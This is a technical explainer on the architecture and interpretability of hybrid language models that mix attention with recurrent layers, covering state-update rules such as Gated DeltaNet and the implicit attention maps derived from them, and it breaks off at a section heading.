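# Interpreting hybrid language models that mix attention with linear-attention or state-space layers

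## What is a hybrid language model, and what would it mean to interpret one?

A hybrid language model has a few attention layers, and the rest are recurrent. Attention layers, which are central to the transformer, store an entry for every earlier token (a word or a piece of a word) and search those entries each time a new token comes in. Recurrent layers keep a summary of fixed size, update it with each token, and never go back to the earlier text. Developers mix the two because the summary takes far less memory and computation than the full store once a text gets long, but models that rely on the summary alone tend to be poor at recalling details.

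Interpreting a model means explaining how its internal computation turns input into output. Researchers have fairly well-established methods for doing this with transformers. Many of these methods start by examining where the attention goes, but most layers in a hybrid have no attention to examine.

### From tokens to attention heads

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, as the blogger 0xkato explains in *How LLMs Actually Work* (2026). The model turns each number into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software running the model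 picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream. It is convenient for interpretability because a researcher can subtract one layer's contribution, or replace it with a different one, and observe how the later layers' outputs change.

Most layers have two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. (In many large models it is a "mixture of experts", a set of networks of which each token passes through only a few.) Only the other part moves information between positions. That part is attention in a transformer, while a hybrid uses attention in some layers and recurrence in the rest.

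An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel. At every position, each head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query specifies what to search for, the key is what the search compares it against, and the value is what the head copies when the two match. For the current position *t* and each position *s* up to and including it, the head takes the dot product of query and key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

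aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d), and the output is oₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose the prompt reads "Ana's locker is green, Ben's is orange. Ana's locker is". At the last position, some head may compute a query that matches the key at "green" far better than any other key. Nearly all the weight then falls on "green", and the head adds the value from that position to the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Later layers can turn it into the answer. The head's attention pattern is the full table of its weights, with a row for each *t* and a column for each *s*.

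### The KV cache and the recurrent state

Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so it stores them for reuse in the KV cache, which grows by one entry per token in every attention layer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the computation needed to compare all positions in a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Attention caches can take up a lot of memory. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024), the report on AI21's hybrid of that name, compares the caches of several models at a length of 256,000 tokens. The smallest Llama-2 model needs 128 GB, more than fits on the 80 GB graphics card Jamba was designed for. Mixtral, a transformer with about as many active parameters as Jamba, needs 32 GB. Jamba needs only 4 GB, because just 4 of its 32 layers are attention layers and only those keep a cache.

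The other 28 layers each keep a recurrent state, a vector or matrix that is the same size after a million tokens as after ten. In MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid that MiniMax describes in *MiniMax-01* (2025), each recurrent layer has 64 heads, and each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix, for a total of about a million numbers per layer. An attention layer in the same model stores 2,048 numbers for every token, so its cache outgrows a recurrent layer's state after 512 tokens and is nearly two thousand times as large at a million tokens.

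A recurrent layer's state has a fixed number of slots, so it cannot hold every earlier token as a separate entry. The layer writes new information into the same matrix that already holds the old. Designs differ mainly in their rules for writing to the state and decaying its contents.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how the proportion of attention layers affects performance. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six recurrent designs and five mixes that ranged from no attention layers to one for every three recurrent layers. The design and mix made little difference on ordinary language benchmarks. Among the smaller models, the best version of each design averaged between 0.436 and 0.456, compared with 0.444 for a plain transformer. But recall of details from a long input improved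 markedly with more attention layers. Wang and colleagues recommend between three and six recurrent layers per attention layer.

Extra attention layers may well improve a hybrid model's benchmark score by doing the recall themselves, but they might equally help the recurrent layers store the right information. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so we have to examine the model's internal computations.

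### Which models are hybrids

Jamba repeats a block of eight layers four times. Each block has one attention layer and seven Mamba layers, which are state-space layers, a type of recurrent layer with roots in control theory. Lieber and colleagues chose this ratio because, in smaller training runs, it needed the least computation of the ratios that gave the best quality. MiniMax-Text-01 has the same proportion but uses lightning attention in place of Mamba. Despite its name, lightning attention is a recurrent layer in the sense used here. It is a form of linear attention, which drops the softmax and can therefore fold all past keys and values into one matrix.

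Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has more attention, with one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. Its successor, Qwen3.5, has the same layer design, which Alibaba says improves speed and lowers cost (release text quoted in Willison's *Qwen3.5*, 2026). Most direct experiments on Gated DeltaNet layers have used Qwen3.5, so what is known about Qwen3-Next is largely inferred from Qwen3.5. Moonshot's Kimi models use a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention, in which each channel of the state decays at its own rate.

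The counts below for Jamba and MiniMax-Text-01 follow from the two reports already named, and those for Kimi K3 follow from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. The rest come from Raschka's overview of hybrid attention and his *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs.

| Model | Year | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio | Type of recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 2024 | 28 | 4 | 7:1 | Mamba |
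| MiniMax-Text-01 | 2025 | 70 | 10 | 7:1 | Lightning attention |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 2025 | 36 | 12 | 3:1 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 20 | 7 | about 3:1 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Ling 2.5 | 2026 | 70 | 10 | 7:1 | Lightning attention |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 2026 | 45 | 15 | 3:1 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 40 | 8 | 5:1 | Mamba-2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 69 | 24 | about 3:1 | Kimi Delta Attention |

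(NVIDIA counts the feed-forward networks of Nemotron 3 Super as 40 further layers. In the other models each layer includes its own.)

All of these are sequential hybrids, in which the two kinds of layer follow one another. Parallel hybrids, such as Falcon-H1 and Hymba, run both side by side within a layer. Wang and colleagues describe Hymba as using softmax attention in some heads of a layer and updating a state in the rest. Their survey also covers more unusual arrangements. Google's RecurrentGemma has two recurrent layers per attention layer, but its attention reaches back only over a window of recent tokens. Older information has to arrive through the recurrent state or by hops from one window to the next. The Zamba models share a single attention block among many recurrent ones. IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H combine attention with Mamba layers.

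How common is all this? Raschka's gallery listed 93 models from 2026 by late November, and 24 of them, about a quarter, contain linear-attention or state-space layers. Among the 23 models dated 1 October or later, the number is five:

- Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro
- a 72-layer extension of Ling 3.0 Flash
- the small Olala v1.0 Mini
- a fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B by Nous Research
- an NVIDIA vision-language model that Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) identifies as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL

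These figures are rough because Raschka chooses which models to include, and several of the 24 are retrained versions of the same few Qwen and Kimi models. The count also leaves out four Liquid AI models that combine attention with short convolutions, which are small filters that cover only the last few tokens.

That one-quarter share may understate how much hybrids matter, since some of the strongest open-weight models are hybrids. In Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of models whose weights anyone can download, the top two are Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a hybrid, and Tencent's Hy4, which has attention in every layer. Some developers have dropped the hybrid design, however. IBM's Granite 4.1 is a plain transformer again, and MiniMax returned to attention in every layer after finding that linear attention did poorly on reasoning and multi-turn tasks, as Raschka recounts in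 *Beyond Standard LLMs*.

Most of the remaining three quarters save memory or computation by other means. Some restrict most attention layers to a window of recent tokens. Others use sparse attention, in which a small extra network selects which earlier tokens to attend to. Developers sometimes also call a mix of windowed and full attention "hybrid", although such models have no recurrent layers. The difference is large for interpretability because a windowed or sparse attention layer still produces an attention pattern. Some models combine recurrent layers with sparse attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 of its predecessor's recurrent layers, but each of its 24 attention layers now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions per query.

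### What attention patterns gave researchers, and what a hybrid takes away

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained models, much as one might reverse-engineer a compiled program. Researchers usually explain a model in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable job.

The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, raising that token's probability. If a story introduces "Orla Venn" and mentions "Orla" again some pages later, the model predicts "Venn", even though it cannot have learned this surname in training.

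In a transformer, this task takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it, so at "Venn" it adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "Orla". The second head is the induction head proper. At the later "Orla", its query effectively searches for a position whose previous token was "Orla". The key at "Venn" matches, so the head copies the value from there. Neither head could do this alone, so it makes sense to call the pair a circuit.

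An induction head is easy to find. A researcher feeds the model a string of random tokens followed by a copy of the same string. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second copy only by copying from the first. The researcher then plots each head's attention pattern and looks for a diagonal stripe, which appears in an induction head because each token in the second copy attends to the token after its own first occurrence.

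Attention patterns became the field's main evidence largely because of that ease. The model already computes the weights, so collecting them takes almost no extra computation, and they are the exact numbers the head uses to mix the values. They also form a table whose rows and columns are tokens, so a person can spot regularities in it and guess what the head is for.

But it is still a guess, because a head can put heavy weight on a token and copy a value that later layers don't use. To find out what a component contributes, researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention.

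The first is ablation, in which researchers remove a component, or set its output to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. If predictions on the repeated string collapse without the supposed induction head, that supports the guess. But they may also collapse only because the later layers received an input unlike anything in training. If the predictions don't collapse, another component may be doing the same job as a backup.

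The second is the transplant, usually called activation patching. The researcher runs two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether Ana's locker is green or blue, and copies a single internal vector from the green run into the blue run. If the model now answers "green", that vector carried the colour. This is more specific than ablation because the model has to produce one particular wrong answer, which general damage would rarely cause.

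These methods are harder to apply to Qwen3-Next, where 36 of the 48 layers have no softmax, no stored entry per token and no table of attention weights. A recurrent layer may well copy a surname from one place to another, but its ordinary computation doesn't show where the surname came from. Removing one token's influence is also awkward, because the layer's state holds the contributions of all earlier tokens added together, whereas in an attention layer a researcher can block a single position and leave the others alone.

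The problem also affects the 12 attention layers. Their patterns can be plotted, but the residual stream they read from has already passed through recurrent layers. If a head puts heavy weight on the word "green", it might be fetching the word itself, or it might be fetching a summary of the whole sentence that the recurrent layers have gathered at that position. The same ambiguity exists in ordinary transformers, because attention layers also mix information across positions. But researchers can trace that mixing back through the attention patterns of earlier layers, while in a hybrid they can trace it back only to the first recurrent layer they reach.

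Ablation and transplants carry over to hybrids much better, since they need only a residual stream, which hybrids have. Recurrent layers also offer a new target. At any point in the text, a recurrent layer holds everything it has kept so far in a state of fixed size (plus, in many designs, a small buffer of the last few tokens), and a researcher can copy that whole state from one run into another. Interpreting a hybrid would mean identifying, for a given behaviour, which layers store the relevant information, which layers look it up, and in what form it passes between them.

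Researchers who want to try this now have models made for the purpose. The research institute Ai2 has released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet layers. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, it is almost identical to the earlier transformer Olmo 3 7B apart from its architecture, so differences in their behaviour are fairly good evidence about the recurrent layers. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added five smaller hybrids, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which its *Introducing Olmicro* describes as fully open. They come with checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can also look for when an ability such as copying first appears.

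## How does a recurrent layer write, forget and read?

Copying a recurrent state from one run into another moves everything the layer has kept. To interpret the effect, a researcher needs to know how the layer writes a fact into the state and reads it back out. In most current hybrids, each head's state is a matrix. At every token, the head writes a value into the matrix under a key and reads from the matrix with a query.

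### Linear attention: values stored under keys

Start from the attention formula and delete the softmax. The output at position *t* is then a sum of earlier values, each weighted by a plain dot product:

oₜ = Σₛ vₛ (kₛ·qₜ)

Write kᵀ for a key laid on its side as a row. The product v kᵀ is a matrix, known as an outer product, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is vᵢkⱼ. Multiplying this matrix by a query q gives v (k·q), so the query can move outside the sum:

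oₜ = (Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ) qₜ

The part in brackets no longer involves the query. The layer can therefore build it up one token at a time and throw the individual keys and values away. This is the recurrent state Sₜ:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Queries and keys have length dₖ, values and outputs have length dᵥ, and the state has dᵥ rows and dₖ columns, all zero at the start. (Many versions also pass queries and keys through a fixed function first, or divide the output by a running total. The formulas here leave that out.)

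Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this is the same computation as an early-1990s design in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another. On this view, the state is a tiny network that turns keys into values, and its weights change with every token.

A recurrent layer that only adds to its state blends values written under the same key. For example, let the key k = (1, 0) stand for Ana's locker, v₁ = (3, 1) for green and v₂ = (1, 4) for orange. Writing v₁ under k gives a state with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), which is green. If Ana later repaints the locker orange, the layer writes v₂ under the same key. The rows become (4, 0) and (5, 0), and the same query returns (4, 5). This is v₁ + v₂, which doesn't show which color came last. An attention layer would also blend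 two values with identical keys, but it keeps them as separate entries, and its keys usually carry position information that distinguishes the entries.

### Decay

The simplest remedy is to shrink the old state a little before each write. Lightning attention does this with a fixed number λ between 0 and 1:

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

A value written at position *s* is multiplied by λᵗ⁻ˢ by the time the layer reaches position *t* (*Various Lengths, Constant Speed*, 2024). If λ is 0.99, about 37 per cent of the value remains after 100 tokens and less than 0.005 per cent after 1,000. The simplified derivation of the update in *MiniMax-01* omits λ, normalisation and gating. However, the algorithm in *Lightning Attention-2* (2024) takes the decay rate as an input, and Wang and colleagues class lightning attention as a fixed-decay design.

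A fixed λ treats a phone number and a filler word alike. Mamba-2, the design that Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, computes the decay afresh from each token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with αₜ between 0 and 1

The head keeps its state almost unchanged when αₜ is close to 1 and clears nearly all of it when αₜ is close to 0. Clearing the state could be useful where one document ends and another begins. By position *t*, a write from position *s* has been scaled by αₛ₊₁ × … × αₜ, and these factors make it possible to draw something like an attention map for the layer. Older recurrent networks already let the input control how much they forget. The original *Mamba* (2023) brought a mechanism of this kind, called selection, to state-space models. In state-space papers, *x* corresponds to the value, *B* to the key and *C* to the query.

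Decay only partly solves the locker problem. With αₜ = 0.5, the query returns half of v₁ plus all of v₂, or (2.5, 4.5). To remove green completely, the head would need αₜ = 0, which would also delete the colour of Ben's locker, stored under the key (0, 1). Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, call decay "a blunt tool" for this reason.

### The delta rule and Gated DeltaNet

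The delta rule changes only what the state holds under the current key. The layer first reads what the state returns for that key, Sₜ₋₁kₜ, and then writes the difference between the new value and this old one:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength βₜ lies between 0 and 1 and, like αₜ, comes from the current token. In the example, the state returns green, (3, 1), for Ana's key. Subtracting green from orange, (1, 4), gives (−2, 3). Adding this difference under Ana's key, (1, 0), with βₜ = 1 leaves the state with rows (1, 0) and (4, 0), so the query now returns v₂, (1, 4). With βₜ = 0.5, it would return the midpoint of green and orange. Ben's entry doesn't change either way, because the dot product of his key and Ana's is zero.

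Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that the overwrite is exact only if the key has length 1. Gated DeltaNet scales its keys and queries to length 1.

Schlag and colleagues tested the two rules on sequences of 40 writes to 20 keys, in which many keys were overwritten, and asked for a key's latest value. Only the model with the delta rule learned the task. They also trained language models of about 90 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The additive model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 31.1 when it read the text in separate 384-word segments. When its state carried over between segments, perplexity rose above 260. A delta-rule model with a state of the same size reached 27.8 under the same carry-over.

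But the delta rule has no quick way to clear the state. When the subject changes, old pairs stay until later writes with overlapping keys happen to replace them. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore combined it with Mamba-2's decay. The result is the rule in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ, and oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. *SWGDN* (2026) writes the formula as two steps, which makes it easier to follow. The layer first shrinks the whole state to αₜSₜ₋₁, then applies the delta rule to the shrunken state. If the state returned some old value for the current key before the update, it returns (1 − βₜ)αₜ times that value plus βₜ times the new one afterwards. For any key at right angles to the current one, it returns αₜ times what it returned before.

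Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026), in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, give the formulas for the two gates:

βₜ = σ(W_β xₜ), and αₜ = exp(−A softplus(W_α xₜ + b))

Here xₜ is the layer's input at the current token, and W_β, W_α, A and b are learned. The sigmoid σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Softplus makes any number positive, so with A positive the exponential also falls between 0 and 1. Each head has just two gate values per token, which a researcher can plot along the text. Neither gate depends directly on the state. This lets the model process many tokens in parallel during training, but the head sets βₜ without looking up whether the key already has a value.

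Yang and colleagues' comparison of trained models with 1.3 billion parameters helps show what each part contributes. They used "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the model must recall one key-value pair from a long stretch of filler. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the model must recall | Filler | Length in tokens | DeltaNet (no decay) | Mamba-2 (no delta rule) | Gated DeltaNet |
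|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | repeated synthetic text | 8,000 | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number | essays | 4,000 | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier | essays | 2,000 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Long random identifier | essays | 4,000 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler gives the state little else to store, so decay only loses the passkey. Essays keep filling the state, so without decay the number becomes hard to recover. This explanation fits the first two rows well. In the last row, the combined rule still fails often, even at the length used for training. Its advantage was also much smaller on real documents of up to 2,000 tokens, where Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 per cent, Mamba-2 29.8 and a transformer 37.0. Two hybrids that added attention over a window of recent tokens beat all three, averaging 39.0 and 40.1.

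### Interference, and how much a state can hold

So far Ana's and Ben's keys have been orthogonal (at right angles), but keys in a real model overlap. Let k₁ = (1, 0) stand for Ana's locker, which is green, and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for Ana's bicycle, which is orange. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. After the additive rule has stored both pairs, a query for the locker returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (3.6, 3.4), which is the value for green plus 0.6 times the value for orange.

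The delta rule fixes only half of this problem. With βₜ = 1, a query for the bicycle returns exactly orange, because that was the last write. A query for the locker returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, or about (2.5, 3.0), because correcting the entry for k₂ also changed what the state returns for k₁. The delta rule takes one step of gradient descent on the error for the newest pair, ½‖Sk − v‖², without constraining the values returned for older pairs.

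Softmax attention handles overlapping keys much better. If the query is 10k₁, the two scores are 10 and 6, ignoring the scaling by √d, and softmax gives the locker 98 per cent of the weight. In linear attention, making the query ten times as long returns the same blend, ten times as large. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, describe this lack of sharpening and the build-up of old writes as trade-offs for linear attention's efficiency.

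A larger state helps a head store more pairs, up to a point. A space of dₖ dimensions has room for at most dₖ mutually orthogonal keys, so a head can hold at most dₖ pairs without interference. Schlag and colleagues trained an additive memory with 64-dimensional keys on lists of 20 to 600 pairs, and errors began to appear at around 60. When they expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began at correspondingly longer lists. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, say that capacity grows with the square of the dimension. The number of entries in the matrix does grow with the square, but each stored value takes up dᵥ of them, so the two statements are compatible.

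Each recurrent head in MiniMax-Text-01 has 128-dimensional keys, so it can keep at most 128 key-value pairs fully separate, while a prompt may run to a million tokens. Beyond 128 pairs, recall gets worse gradually. Two random keys of length 1 in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so interference from one other pair hardly matters. But if an additive memory holds 1,000 unrelated pairs with values of similar size, the combined leakage from the others is nearly three times the size of the value being retrieved. Decay reduces the leakage by letting most pairs fade, which does no harm if those pairs aren't needed later.

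Whatever the size of its state, a recurrent layer reads each token once and has to compress it before it is clear what later queries will need. *MiniMax-01* observes that softmax attention can also be written as a recurrence, with a smaller running state than lightning attention has. But softmax attention goes back to the first token for every new query, so it rereads the whole text with that query available.

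Pari and colleagues measured how large a state this can require. They gave a four-layer Gated DeltaNet model examples of one or more mathematical functions (each multiplication by a random 8 by 8 matrix), then a few unlabelled examples of one of them and a new input. Predicting the output well took a state of about 3,000 numbers with one function and about 3 million with three, although recognising which of the three was in use took only about 3,000. When the model could reread the examples of the relevant function before answering, a state of 111,000 numbers did better than a single-pass state of 3.1 million.

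A recurrent model can fail to recall something even when its state is large enough to hold it. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained very small recurrent models to retrieve one of four pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. Accuracy was at chance even on the shortest sequences. They then trained the same architecture with a curriculum based on the distance between the pairs and the question. Between five and seven runs in ten succeeded, depending on the variant, and in those runs accuracy rose from 2 per cent to 100 per cent. The state had room for four pairs all along, but ordinary training had not taught the model to keep the distractors from interfering with them. These models had far fewer parameters than any practical language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but I expect the distinction between storage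 and training to matter at any scale.

### The short convolution and the output gate

Two more parts of the layer affect what goes into the state and what comes out. The first is the short convolution, a small filter that the layer applies to queries, keys and values before they reach the state. With the usual width of four, the key that the layer actually uses is

k′ₜ = c₀⊙kₜ + c₁⊙kₜ₋₁ + c₂⊙kₜ₋₂ + c₃⊙kₜ₋₃

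where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The weights c₀ to c₃ are learned and stay the same for every text. The filter never looks ahead, and it treats each channel (each position in the vector) separately. It lets the layer store "Venn" under a key that already contains some of "Orla", the token before it, which is why the convolution comes up so often in work on induction.

Boesch and Wee count the convolution as adding no recurrent state because its reach is so short. However, a model generating text must still keep the filter's last three inputs, and a researcher who transplants only the matrix Sₜ does not transfer them. In Gated DeltaNet, the gates αₜ and βₜ bypass the convolution and depend only on the current token's vector.

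The second part is the output gate. After the query has read from the state, Gated DeltaNet normalises the result and multiplies it element by element by a gate computed from the current token. A final learned matrix then maps the product into the residual stream. Mamba-2 follows much the same order, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes as local mixing, decayed update, read-out and gate. The gate complicates interpretation because it can completely block a fact from reaching later layers, even when the state contains the fact and the query retrieves it. Finding a fact in Sₜ therefore doesn't mean that the model uses it at that token.

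### States without an address

Some recurrent layers have no matrix at all. RecurrentGemma builds on Griffin, as *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) notes, and the recurrent layer in *Griffin* (2024) keeps a single vector hₜ. Apart from a scaling factor on the input, its update is

hₜ = aₜ⊙hₜ₋₁ + iₜ⊙xₜ

The input gate iₜ controls how much of each element of the input enters the state. The decay aₜ equals a^(c·rₜ), where each element has its own learned *a* between 0 and 1, *c* is a constant and rₜ is a second gate. When rₜ is near 0, aₜ is near 1 and the element keeps its old content.

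Each element of hₜ has its own decay and input, and never mixes with the others during the update. To read the state, the layer multiplies it element by element by an output gate (*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, 2024). The state has no keys for a query to address. With a matrix state, a layer can use the text to store green under Ana's key and orange under Ben's, then retrieve either with a later query. In RecurrentGemma's vector state, the trained weights determine which elements store a colour, and the layer can only scale those elements up or down when it reads them.

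The original Mamba, which Jamba uses, falls between the two. Each channel has its own small state vector, typically with 16 numbers. But all the channels share the same *B* and *C* at each token, so their vectors can be stacked into a matrix with one row per channel and 16 columns, in which *B* acts as a short key and *C* as a short query. Mamba also lets every entry of this matrix decay at its own rate, while Mamba-2 has one rate per head.

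### RWKV and the finer gates

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models whose versions cover most of this range. RWKV-4 has a vector state made up of two running totals, one of values weighted by exp(kₜ) and one of the weights themselves. Both decay at a fixed rate in each channel. Dividing the first total by the second gives a weighted average of past values, somewhat like softmax attention, but kₜ only sets how much a token counts and isn't compared with a query. RWKV-5 moved to a matrix state, and RWKV-6 made the decay depend on the input.

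RWKV-7 uses a form of the delta rule, with a 64 by 64 state in each head. Unlike Gated DeltaNet, it uses one key, κₜ, to remove old content and another, kₜ, to write the new value. It also replaces the short convolution with a "token shift" that mixes each token's vector with the previous token's.

Three of the newest designs replace single-number gates with vectors. In the table, αₜ is a vector of decay rates, and Diag(αₜ) is a matrix with those rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

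| Design | Update |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(Diag(αₜ) − κₜ(aₜ⊙κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − (bₜ⊙kₜ)kₜᵀ) + (uₜ⊙vₜ)kₜᵀ |

In RWKV-7, the vector aₜ sets how much to remove in each key channel. Peng and colleagues keep each decay factor above about 0.55 to keep training stable. Decay alone therefore needs a few tokens in a row to nearly empty the state, while in Gated DeltaNet it can do so in one.

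Kimi Delta Attention changes only the decay, so its βₜ still controls both how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new one to write. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces βₜ with an erase gate bₜ, which acts on key channels, and a write gate uₜ, which acts on value channels. If every element of both gates equals the same scalar βₜ, the rule reduces to Kimi Delta Attention, and if all the decay rates are also equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

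It is still unclear whether the extra control improves performance. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found Gated DeltaNet-2 the best overall in their tests at 1.3 billion parameters, especially at retrieving one of several competing pairs from a long text. Cerruti and colleagues, who trained models of 350 million parameters, got their lowest prediction error from Kimi Delta Attention. The finer gates make the layers harder to interpret. In Gated DeltaNet, one number per head sets how much of the old state survives a token, while in Kimi Delta Attention that amount depends on which key a later query uses.

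## Can a recurrent layer be given an attention map?

A researcher can calculate a table of attention weights for a recurrent layer, even though the layer never computes one itself. At each position, the layer reads from its state a weighted sum of earlier values. The weights depend only on the keys, queries and gates, which are easy to record. Researchers call this table, which has a row for each output position and a column for each earlier token, the layer's implicit attention matrix.

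For some recurrent layers, this table can be read much like an ordinary attention pattern. Gated DeltaNet's table is harder to read because later tokens can erase part of what earlier tokens wrote.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Take Mamba-2's update, Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and start from an empty state. Substituting each state into the next gives

S₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ

S₂ = α₂v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

S₃ = α₂α₃v₁k₁ᵀ + α₃v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

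Reading the state at position *i* with the query qᵢ then gives a weighted sum of values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼvⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ) × αⱼ₊₁ × … × αᵢ

In Mamba-2, the weight of token *j* is the match between query and key, multiplied by the fraction of the token's write that remains in the state. The two factors separate because each decay is a single number, as *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows. In the original Mamba, decay rates differ between entries of the state, so the factors don't separate, and each channel has its own map.

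In Gated DeltaNet, a matrix multiplies the old state instead of a number. Call it Aₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ), so that the update becomes Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ. The same substitution gives

Mᵢⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀAⱼ₊₁Aⱼ₊₂…Aᵢqᵢ

Read from left to right, the expression starts with the key of token *j*, scaled by its write strength. Each later token *t* changes that key. When βₜ = 1, the matrix I − kₜkₜᵀ removes the component of the key along kₜ and keeps the perpendicular component. *DeltaNet Explained (Part III)* uses the same geometric picture. A smaller βₜ removes only part of the component along kₜ. The decay αₜ shrinks whatever is left. After the last step, the layer compares the query with the modified key instead of the original.

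The derivation also covers RWKV-7 and Kimi Delta Attention if Aₜ is the matrix that multiplies the old state in those designs. In every case, multiplying the weights by the values gives exactly what the query reads from the state.

### A worked example of erasure

In the earlier example of Ana's locker and bicycle, the keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). With every α and β set to 1, the matrix A₂ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so the locker's surviving key after the second write is (0.64, −0.48). The table compares the weights for three possible queries with those from a formula that leaves out erasure and uses only (qᵢ·kⱼ), βⱼ and the decays.

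| Query | Locker | Bicycle | Locker, no erasure | Bicycle, no erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.48 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The second query equals the bicycle's key. The layer returns the bicycle's colour and nothing from the locker, but the formula without erasure gives the locker a weight of 0.6. A researcher relying on that formula would conclude that the head mixes up the two objects, even though the delta rule prevented this.

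The locker has a weight of −0.48 for the third query, even though that query is at right angles to the locker's key. Before the second write, the state returned 0.6 times the locker's colour for the bicycle's key, so the delta rule subtracted that amount when it wrote the bicycle's colour. The third query, (0, 1), has an overlap of 0.8 with the bicycle's key, so it retrieves 0.8 of the subtraction.

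### Reading weights that can be negative

In a softmax pattern, a weight of 0.64 means that a token supplies 64 per cent of the mixture. Here the weights in the first row add up to 1.24 and those in the third to 0.32, so they can't be read as proportions. Gated DeltaNet also rescales what each head reads before passing it on, so doubling every weight in a row would change the head's output very little. The ratios between weights within a row are informative, but comparing weights across rows is risky.

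A negative weight means that the head subtracts the token's value rather than ignoring the token. A plot that starts its colour scale at zero would hide the −0.48, and one that uses absolute values would make it look like ordinary attention. Averaging several heads can also make a token disappear from the map if one head adds its value and another subtracts it.

The map also complicates interventions, because "blocking a token" could reasonably describe two different ones. The bicycle affects the first query by adding its own colour and by reducing the locker's weight from 1.0 to 0.64. Its column in the map contains only the first effect. Setting that column to zero leaves the locker's weight at 0.64, so it tests only the bicycle's own contribution. Skipping the bicycle's update altogether returns the locker's weight to 1.0, so it tests both effects together.

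### The first maps of Mamba

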